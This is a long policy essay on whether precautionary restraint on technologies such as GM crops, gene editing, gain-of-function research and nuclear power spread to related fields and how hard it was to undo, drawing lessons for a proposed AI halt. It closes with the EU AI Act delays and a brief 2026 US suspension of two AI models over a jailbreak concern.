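The most convincing study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, looks at a single set of rules. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. The study found that the share of companies producing patents drops sharply just below this size. To check that the rules were responsible, the researchers looked at times when foreign demand for a company's exports rose for reasons outside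 its control. Companies normally respond by innovating more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The evidence about individual companies is strong, but the national figure depends on the model. The lost patents were for incremental improvements. Companies near the threshold were no less likely to produce radical inventions, perhaps because only a big success made it worthwhile to grow past 50 employees. Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney had earlier compared countries and found the opposite, that strong job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

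### Other countries slowed too

Growth records from other countries make the timing of the American slowdown look like weaker evidence that regulation caused it. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, annual growth in income per person fell from 4.1% before 1973 to 1.8% afterwards in Western Europe, and from 8.1% to 2.3% in Japan. In the United States it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. According to Vogel, American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones at the time. If those rules were the main cause of the slowdown, the United States should have slowed the most.

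Europe and Japan grew quickly after the Second World War by adopting machines and methods that Americans already used. Their growth later slowed partly because this became harder as the gap closed. Cross-country comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because ideas spread between countries. If regulation slowed invention in the country with the most advanced technology, other countries would have had less to copy and would have slowed as well, whatever their own rules.

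The oil shock fits the date of the productivity slowdown better than regulation does. The economist William Nordhaus found that the slowdown of the 1970s was concentrated in the American industries that used the most energy. Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin found 77 sharp and lasting productivity slowdowns across many countries. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015), they list energy-price shocks among the significant global causes. However, American productivity growth stayed low for another decade after oil became cheap again in 1986, so the shock can explain the sudden fall in growth but not the slow recovery.

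A second shared slowdown began in the mid-2000s. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) found in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* that it affected the United States and the large European economies, and that it started in the United States before the financial crisis. They mainly blame the end of a temporary boost from computers and the internet. The number of pages of federal rules was growing slowly by then, which weakens the case that regulation caused the slowdown. Dawson suggests that the accumulated stock of rules might have started to do more harm. That is possible, but a theory that blames fast growth in rules for one slowdown and an old stock of rules for the next is very difficult to disprove.

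European evidence that precaution slows technological progress is mixed. Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, notes that European economies stopped catching up with American productivity after the mid-1990s, around the time that the EU adopted the precautionary principle. But Fernald and colleagues found that total factor productivity growth rose in Germany and France between 1995 and 2007. Italy and Spain did badly, though all four countries were subject to the same EU rules on chemicals and genetically modified crops.

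Ageing probably contributed to the later slowdown, since a workforce that grows slowly needs fewer new companies. It can't explain the slowdown that began in 1973, when the large postwar generation was just starting work. *Why is Productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research on five advanced economies after 2005 and found that no single explanation was enough.

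### Sectors, the economy and precaution

There is good evidence that regulation slowed particular sectors, for example by delaying new drugs and raising the cost of nuclear reactors. The economist Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved a type of medical device into a category with easier approval. Inventors then produced more and better devices of that type than of comparable types, and the rate of serious injuries did not measurably rise. This is close to a direct test of the strong precautionary principle, because the FDA relaxed the requirement to show safety before sale. The agency presumably chose devices it already thought were fairly safe, so the result may not hold for riskier ones.

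The case that regulation slowed the whole economy is weaker, though some effect is likely. Aghion and colleagues found that one country's labour rules reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, and many other rules must reduce it too. The estimates of one or two points are too unstable to trust. A loss of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year from all regulation seems reasonable, compared with a total slowdown of about 1.2 points.

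Nobody has shown that precaution in particular slowed the whole economy, and the usual data are badly suited to showing it. In Goldschlag and Tabarrok's figures, if the EPA's rules count as 100, the tax authorities' count as 41 and the FDA's as only 7. A study that combines all these rules mostly measures ones that have nothing to do with whether a new technology must be proved safe.

In 1978, the economist Edward Denison estimated that new rules on pollution and workers' safety had made American business about 1.4% less productive by 1975 than it would have been under 1967 conditions. That is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, and many of the rules dealt with known harms such as smog rather than unproven ones. But Denison counted only the labour and capital that companies used to comply, so his estimate leaves out any inventions that the rules prevented.

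Precaution could still have caused a significant loss. Suppose it reduced productivity growth by two points a year in industries that make up a tenth of the economy. National growth would then fall by about 0.2 points a year, which would leave the country about 8% poorer after 45 years than it would otherwise have been. Economists' measurements are consistent with a loss of that size and with a loss close to zero. In either case, most of the slowdown since 1973 must have had other causes.

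## When other technologies were restrained, did the restraint stay confined?

National growth figures can't show whether restraint on one technology spread to closely related ones. Individual cases are more useful, provided we ask of each one who restrained what, for how long, and whether the restraint also held back related technologies.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has compiled a list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, of technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. The group has investigated three: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It lists eleven others as plausible cases, including human genetic engineering and, in some countries, genetically modified crops.

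The list could easily mislead someone studying whether restraint spreads. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* says the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and sought only cases where restraint had succeeded. The list therefore can't show how often attempts at restraint fail. It also misses technologies abandoned so early that nobody remembers them. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts admits that it is unclear who could have profited from the three technologies it investigated, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation.

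The list also treats each technology separately, so it doesn't show when a restraint spread, as the one on vaccine trials clearly did. AI Impacts blames the rarity of these trials on ethics boards, which American law has required since 1974. Congress passed that law after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But the rules that followed covered research on "human subjects" in general, and universities came to apply them to surveys and oral history as well as medical experiments.

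### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, the biologist Robert Pollack learned that a laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes his fear that the resulting bacteria might cause cancer in people. Recombinant DNA techniques, which join DNA from different organisms, improved quickly over the next three years, and more scientists began to worry.

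In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg, who ran the Stanford laboratory, published a letter asking colleagues to put off some of this work. *Trust in Science* explains that the letter covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and combining bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work, with safety measures matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes James Watson and John Tooze, who described how calls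 for a moratorium gave way to a "worldwide boom industry" in almost eight years.

Restraint did spread from town to town. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for it. The city asked a board of ordinary residents to decide whether the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", a standard among the strictest versions of the precautionary principle anyone has tried. The board allowed most of the research under rules somewhat tougher than the NIH's. The biologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade experiments that were legal elsewhere, and Walter Gilbert took some of his experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

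By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed similar rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the rules helped. When Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the political fight there was over, while nearby towns were still unpredictable. Biogen later worked with the city to revive its ordinance, which the council had repealed by accident. But the managers cared most about being close to Harvard and MIT, and biotechnology also boomed around San Francisco, where companies looked for lenient towns. The safer conclusion is that the rules did little lasting harm.

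Scheffler also describes campaigners who moved from one technology to another. Residents of Mission Hill in Boston had spent years fighting a diesel power plant for the local hospitals. When a biotechnology company wanted to open a laboratory nearby, people circulated flyers to ask whether DNA work would be more of the same, and hundreds came to the hearings. The city passed an ordinance modelled on Cambridge's, and the laboratory opened.

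### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Germany made human cloning a crime in 1990, and many other countries banned it after British scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. The bans have lasted, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. The most closely related valuable technology was embryonic stem cell research. These cells can grow into any tissue, and scientists hoped to obtain them from cloned embryos.

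Cloning bans didn't cause the restrictions on stem-cell research in the United States. Congress refused to fund research that destroys embryos in 1996, a year before the public learned of Dolly, the cloned sheep. President Bush limited federal funding in 2001 because of the same belief, that an embryo has a right to life. That belief looks like a common cause of the restrictions on both technologies. In Britain, where fewer politicians held it, the government outlawed cloning babies in 2001 but allowed scientists to clone embryos for research the same year. The value of stem cells protected cloning in the US. The House of Representatives twice voted to ban cloning both for babies and for research, but the Senate wouldn't give up the research, and there is still no federal law against cloning a baby.

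Scientists reacted to gene editing of human embryos much as they had to recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* points out that informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a conference. This time the restraint lasted. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first edited babies in 2018.

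Gene therapy for existing patients, whose children don't inherit the changes, continued to advance. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, the main gene-editing tool, for sickle-cell disease. These regulators could easily distinguish treating a patient from making heritable changes.

In the United States, a restriction aimed mainly at gene editing also blocked a closely related technique, mitochondrial replacement. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and doctors can replace them in an egg or embryo with a donor's. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial in which an embryo is intentionally modified in a heritable way. That wording covers mitochondrial replacement, so American doctors can't offer it. Britain wrote separate rules for the technique in 2015, and doctors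 in Newcastle had reported eight healthy births by 2025.

### Gain-of-function research

In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause immediately affected related work too. It stopped 21 projects, including some that adapted the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments. The NIH later decided that ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS, should continue, and exempted them.

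The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review. The pause had covered three kinds of virus, but the review covered any germ that might cause a pandemic. The restraint therefore spread modestly, though the wider scope had little effect because officials sent only a handful of projects for review.

Much broader restraint followed in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. His definition could apply to almost any infectious agent or toxin. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause was not meant to cover. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline for writing a permanent policy. The earlier pause probably did little to cause this broader restraint. Covid-19 had killed millions of people in the meantime, and many Americans,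 including the president, believed that it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

### Ozone and the climate

People usually cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as restraint that worked and did not spread to other technologies. Almost every country agreed to phase out CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries stopped making them by 1996, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers, and poorer countries by 2010.

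The restraint on CFCs spread to their replacements. Manufacturers first switched to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and governments added those to the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Manufacturers then switched to HFCs, which do no damage to ozone but trap a lot of heat. In 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs under the same treaty, even though it was written to protect the ozone layer. Some of these cuts would have happened anyway, since the EU had been restricting HFCs for climate reasons since 2006, but the existing treaty made a worldwide agreement much easier.

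This kind of spread is hard to object to. Governments had good evidence that each gas was harmful, substitutes were available or nearly ready, and people could keep using refrigerators. The argument against a halt on AI depends instead on restraint spreading to technologies that society would be better off not restraining.

Outdoor geoengineering has been heavily restrained in practice, though little by law. For decades, most climate scientists avoided even discussing whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2006, the chemist Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, argued in a leading journal for studying it. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Outdoor tests remained very difficult. In 2021, a Harvard team wanted to test its equipment on a balloon flight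 in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, as did environmental groups, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024. AI Impacts notes that one objection to experiments, that nobody has shown the method to be safe, is circular because showing that would require experiments.

Ordinary climate science and computer modelling of geoengineering have both flourished. But Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 restrained an older technology along with geoengineering. They banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather, temperature or sunlight, which includes cloud seeding, a method western states have used for decades to produce more snow. Neither Tennessee nor Florida was seeding clouds, so the bans made little difference to them.

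### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is the strongest evidence that restraint on one technology spreads to others. In 1990, the European Community adopted a law specifically for genetically modified organisms, which applied because of how an organism was made, even if the product was otherwise ordinary. The American government, by contrast, had decided in 1986 to judge biotechnology products under existing laws on food, pesticides and medicines.

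The public turned against modified food in the late 1990s, after the mad cow scandal, and between 1998 and 2004 EU governments approved no new modified crops. They replaced the 1990 law with a stricter one in 2001. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop, a maize, mostly in Spain. The law is only part of the reason. Supermarkets had promised not to stock modified crops, and *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, a statement by opponents of the crops that the campaign group GMWatch published, attributes their near absence to resistance from consumers and the market.

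The 2001 law exempted mutagenesis, the general term for causing mutations, and this exemption became very important. Since the middle of the twentieth century, breeders have treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the plants they liked. Golden Promise, a barley that distillers used for Scotch whisky, was bred this way. Legislators didn't want to outlaw such crops, and they explained in a preamble that the exemption was meant for methods with a long record of safety.

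CRISPR, which arrived in 2012, lets a breeder change a chosen stretch of a plant's DNA without adding anything from another species, and the result may be identical to a natural mutation. A French farmers' union asked the courts whether this counted as exempt mutagenesis. An adviser to the EU's highest court recommended a broad reading of the exemption, but in July 2018 the judges decided that it covered only methods that already had a long safety record in 2001, which excluded every technique invented since. Wheat with one edited gene now needed the same approval as wheat with a gene from a bacterium, while wheat with thousands of random mutations from radiation needed none.

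The judges applied the existing restraint on older crops to gene editing through the same statute, which meets the tests for spread better than anything that happened after Three Mile Island. Countries with different laws made different choices. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that many governments created easier routes for plants with small edits, and lists approvals in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines.

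Restraint seems to have reached gene editing through the inherited statute on modified crops, and public distrust explains why politicians were slow to change that statute. England provides partial evidence. After Britain left the EU, Parliament passed a law in 2023 that freed simple gene-edited plants in England from the old rules but kept those rules for other modified crops, even though the English public had not suddenly warmed to modified food. Europeans might still have been wary of gene editing under any law, so one could argue that restraint on both technologies had a common cause.

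### What the rules did to research

The EU's approval process can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who favour gene editing, put the cost of development under these rules at several tens of millions. The two figures may not include the same things, but a small company breeding apples couldn't afford either. Regnault-Roger and colleagues say only large multinationals could, although distrust of those companies was a big part of the opposition to modified food.

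Companies reacted early. Applications for field trials of modified organisms in the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. In a 2003 survey by Karine Lheureux and colleagues for the European Commission, 61% of private companies said they had cancelled research on such organisms in the previous four years. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012.

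The loss from the 2018 ruling itself is harder to estimate. Regnault-Roger and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,000 studies of gene-edited crops, but only about ten varieties had approval for sale anywhere in the world. If so few products have emerged where the rules are lenient, strict European rules can't have kept many off the market yet. They may have done more damage by discouraging people from starting to develop new varieties.

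The restraint also reached some medicines. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry DNA into a patient's cells, and European law treats that virus as a genetically modified organism. Researchers who wanted to test such a therapy needed environmental as well as medical approval, and each country had its own procedure. In July 2020, the EU suspended the environmental requirement for Covid-19 treatments and vaccines because it was causing delays. Yet Europeans have used insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s with almost no protest. Patients take the purified product, and the bacteria stay in the factory, so the rules on releasing organisms don't apply.

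### African regulation

Europe's caution about genetically modified crops also affected policy in Africa. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was modified. Officials worried about health and feared that farmers would plant the grain and lose customers in Europe. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European aid agencies, campaign groups and food buyers had persuaded African governments to adopt rules that suited rich countries with plenty to eat. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012, soon after a French team claimed that modified maize caused tumours in rats. The journal retracted the paper a year later, but Kenya's government kept the ban until 2022.

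Paarlberg probably gives Europe too much of the blame. South Africa also trades heavily with Europe, yet its farmers have grown modified crops since the 1990s. African governments also had their own reasons to distrust foreign seed companies. And the restraint on modified crops mostly spread to other countries, not to other technologies. When gene editing arrived, several African countries did not follow the EU. Nigeria in 2020 and Kenya in 2022 published guidelines that let many edited crops avoid the rules for modified ones.

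### The reform of 2026

The EU has now reversed much of the 2018 ruling for plants. On 17 June 2026 it adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques", which include targeted gene editing. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, the main change is that officials will look at the finished plant's characteristics instead of how it was created.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from most of the rules for genetically modified organisms. Their seed bags must still carry a label, and organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes and any edited to tolerate herbicides or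 produce a known insecticide. These still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states can ban their cultivation.

The new law will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the European Commission says the old rules bind gene-edited plants until then. The rules for older modified crops will therefore have extended to gene-edited plants for ten years after the ruling, and they will continue to cover gene-edited animals and microbes, which the new law leaves out.

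Opponents are trying to stop the reform in court. Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders have each sued, according to the campaign group GMWatch in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, supports the Slovak case and says the law violates the precautionary principle. England's reform also faces a legal challenge. In *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, Case (2026) reported in October that the challenge could force changes to the rules and would return to court in November.

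### Why some restraint spread

| Restrained technology | Who restrained it, and when | Did restraint reach close relatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists everywhere, 1974–75, then milder rules | Very little |
| Human cloning | Many countries, since the 1990s | Stem-cell research faced limits, but for other reasons |
| Heritable gene editing | About 75 countries | Gene therapy: no. Mitochondrial replacement: yes, in the US |
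| Gain-of-function research | US government funding, 2014–17 and since 2025 | Yes, to some work on treatments; broader limits after Covid-19 |
| CFCs | Nearly every country, since 1987 | Yes, to harmful substitutes |
| Outdoor geoengineering | Scientists, protesters and a few US states | Modelling: no. Cloud seeding: yes, in those states |
| Genetically modified crops | EU, since 1990 | Gene-edited crops: yes. Gene therapy trials: delays. Insulin: no |

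The wording of a restraint best explains whether it spread. Berg's letter named two types of experiment, so a biologist doing something else could ignore it. The EU's law covered a whole way of making organisms and exempted only what was already familiar. It therefore applied to inventions its drafters had never heard of, including gene editing, without anyone having to decide that they were dangerous. Congress made a similar mistake with embryos. The Montreal Protocol lists particular chemicals, and governments have extended it only by examining each new gas and agreeing that it was harmful.

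It also helped to keep restraint from spreading when neighbouring technologies had valuable uses, especially ones that patients wanted. Diabetics needed insulin, and the hope of treating paralysis and Parkinson's disease led Californians to vote $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. The EU found a way around its own rules within months for Covid-19 vaccines. Gene-edited crops had no such supporters in Europe, where food was already plentiful and cheap and most of the benefit would have gone to farmers and seed companies.

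Control by experts is a less reliable protection than scientists like to think. The biologists who restrained recombinant DNA research loosened the rules as they learned more. But climate scientists also controlled their own field, and they kept geoengineering off limits for decades. The EU's food safety agency repeatedly found genetically modified crops safe, and ministers still refused to approve them.

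Organised opposition matters mostly when it lasts. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led a fierce campaign against Harvard's laboratory in 1976. By 1982 he wanted the jobs and taxes that biotechnology would bring, and Scheffler reports that he privately told one company's chief executive that he wanted the firm to come but would "roast" him in public. European opponents of genetically modified crops had organic farmers as allies, who had a lasting reason to keep fighting because they earned a premium for avoiding those crops.

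These explanations are plausible, but seven cases are too few to establish them. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the factors tend to occur together. The cases are also famous ones, and restraint that spread quietly to a minor technology would be easy to miss.

In every case where restraint clearly spread, it spread to a closely related technology, such as a substitute chemical or a newer way of editing plants. None of the seven cases provides good evidence of spread to an unrelated field. But most of these technologies were restrained only in some countries, so scientists and companies could continue elsewhere, as Gilbert and BASF did. Only the recombinant DNA moratorium and the Montreal Protocol covered nearly the whole world. The moratorium lasted seven months, and the protocol applied to products that industry soon had replacements for. There is no precedent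 for a worldwide halt, lasting decades, on a technology that a billion people already use.

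## How hard is precautionary regulation to undo?

The EU took eight years to reverse most of its court's ruling on gene-edited plants, and breeders must wait two more before the new law applies. Opponents of a long halt on AI expect worse. They think even restrictions announced as temporary become entrenched, meaning they outlive the reasons for them. The best test is to look at restrictions that governments later tried to lift, and see how long that took and whether the industry recovered.

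### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power when it declared the three-month moratorium of 2011, which Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses as its example of a temporary stop that became permanent. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, so the last would close in the early 2020s. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the phase-out but gave the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen.

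The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Three days later, Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives for three months, and the authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down in the meantime. Before the three months ended, the Greens had won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed since 1953. At the end of June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three run through the winter, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

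Merkel's moratorium suspended a roughly three-month-old relaxation of the phase-out, and Germany then went back to something close to the 2002 timetable. This is a weak example of a pause that grew by itself and a better example of a failed reversal. The phase-out law, which had an end date and an organised party behind it, survived a government's attempt to weaken it.

Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor since 2025, has called the country's nuclear phase-out a mistake, but it would now be hard to reverse. The utilities have accepted compensation, are dismantling the reactors, and have said they don't want to run them again.

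Japan, where the accident happened, shut down its reactors faster than Germany did. It had 54, and by May 2012 none was running, because each had closed for a routine inspection and local politicians wouldn't agree to restart it. The government planned to abandon nuclear power by the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the plan. A new regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. In January 2026, Tepco, which owned the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the fifteenth in the country to return to service.

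Japan never set a legal end date for nuclear power. Its utilities could restart their reactors if they met a safety standard, and most kept their plants and staff ready in case they did. Idle reactors were also obviously expensive, because the country imports nearly all its fuel and has no power lines to its neighbours. Even so, the recovery has been slow and partial. Owners have given up on 21 of the 54 reactors, and others have produced no power for well over a decade.

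### American nuclear reform

American regulators began to undo some of the damage in 1989, when the NRC offered utilities a single licence to build and run a plant with a design it had already approved. This was meant to prevent the changes during construction that had made plants like Sequoyah so expensive. Congress supported the new process in 1992 and added subsidies in 2005. Utilities then started four large reactors. They abandoned two in South Carolina in 2017 and finished two at Vogtle in Georgia, years late and far over budget. Better licensing was not enough to revive an industry that had lost the skills to build reactors.

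Congress tried again in 2019, when it ordered the NRC to write new rules suited to unfamiliar types of reactor. The NRC took until March 2026 to finish them. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, lowered fees for companies with advanced designs and made the agency revise its mission statement. By the end of November 2025, the NRC had completed 30 of the 36 tasks it identified under the act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors.

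President Trump went further in May 2025, giving the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. He also told it to reconsider the ALARA rule on radiation doses and the linear no-threshold model behind it. This model assumes that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small, so no dose is completely harmless. The model is difficult to test because scientists can hardly tell cancers caused by low doses of radiation from cancers with other causes (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

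In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target for the deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year", as Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. The expected dates below come from the 1 September version of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026):

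| Subject of the rule | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing for new types of reactor (ordered in 2019) | Final since March 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | In force since May 2026 |
| Use of test data from government demonstration reactors | Final since October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when opponents contest a licence | Final since October 2026 |
| Fewer reviews by the independent safety committee | Announced as final in November 2026 |
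| Security | Proposed; final rule expected January 2027 |
| Very small reactors | Proposed; final rule expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection, including ALARA | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |
| Siting, licensing and safety oversight | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |

The NRC has mostly finished the rules about its own procedures. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026), an NRC announcement, describes the rule on test data as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under Trump's order. That rule came 17 months after the order. The changes that could most affect how a reactor must be designed, or where a company can build it, are still proposals.

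### The safety objections

The radiation proposal would abolish ALARA but keep the legal dose limits, which are 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. Operators would have to take more precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports objections from several experts. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to improve ALARA instead. He points out that the agency would also raise the dose that a plant's emissions may give a hypothetical person living at its boundary from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

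The NRC estimated in 2022 that radiation causes 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. At that rate, an extra 15 millirem adds about a 1 in 115,000 risk of fatal cancer for each year that somebody lives at the fence. Neighbours live farther away and would receive a smaller dose.

Workers have more to lose. Kathryn Higley, who heads a council that Congress chartered to advise on radiation, notes that the American limit of 5 rem a year is well above the average of 2 rem a year that the international radiation commission recommends. ALARA has kept actual doses far below either figure. On the same estimate, someone who received 5 rem a year for 30 years would have an added 9% chance of dying of cancer, compared with 3.5% at 2 rem. The NRC and the industry say doses will stay low anyway, because work in areas with high radiation is slow and expensive. They are probably right about most plants,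 but a lower limit for workers would remove the need to rely on this prediction about employers.

Abolishing ALARA may not save much money either, since it was probably a minor cause of high costs. Nieh doesn't expect major changes at existing large plants, though he thinks clearer rules could help companies that design small ones.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now send proposed rules to the White House for approval. Nieh told Murphy that the agency still makes its own decisions. If people believe that politicians forced the NRC to approve a reactor, an accident there could lead to stricter rules than the ones Trump removed. Finan (2026) similarly argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that the reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public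 confidence.

### Has construction followed?

The clearest improvement so far is faster reviews. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) reports that TerraPower received a construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming after an 18-month review, rather than the 27 months the NRC had planned. Reviews of two more projects, Long Mott in Texas and Clinch River in Tennessee, are expected to take about 18 months too. These times are much closer to the average before the Calvert Cliffs ruling than after it.

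But TerraPower applied in 2024, before Trump's order. The alliance credits disciplined project management and clear communication for much of the reduction in review times, and neither requires a change in the law. No reactor that received its permit after the ADVANCE Act has sold electricity yet, though it is too early to expect one to. Whether the new rules make reactors cheaper will not be clear until the 2030s.

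### Supersonic flight over land

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms. In June 2025, Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to repeal the ban by 3 December that year. The agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The ban is still in force after 53 years, and AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* reports that the agency hopes to finish by mid-2027.

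The proposal would allow any aircraft whose boom raises the pressure at the ground by less than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times as strong. A plane can meet the proposed standard by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, because the warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this in early 2025.

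The old rule on supersonic airliners limited speed, although the problem was noise. A company that designed a quieter one still couldn't sell it for supersonic flights across the United States, so companies had little reason to reduce the noise. A noise limit in 1973 would have kept Concorde out just as well and might have allowed quieter airliners to fly supersonic decades earlier. A halt on AI could have the same flaw if it capped computation indefinitely and gave developers no safety standard they could meet.

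### The short record on AI

Governments have so far loosened their restrictions on AI quickly. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply two years later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and partly because it feared Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of these duties until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. They also tightened the law in one respect, by banning AI that makes fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

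A commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's blog mentions another case, the US government's "pause on the Fable rollout", though the models were already available when the government intervened. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government cited national security and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

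Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The White House cleared both models after a cybersecurity review. On 1 July, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported that access was returning. The suspension had lasted less than three weeks.

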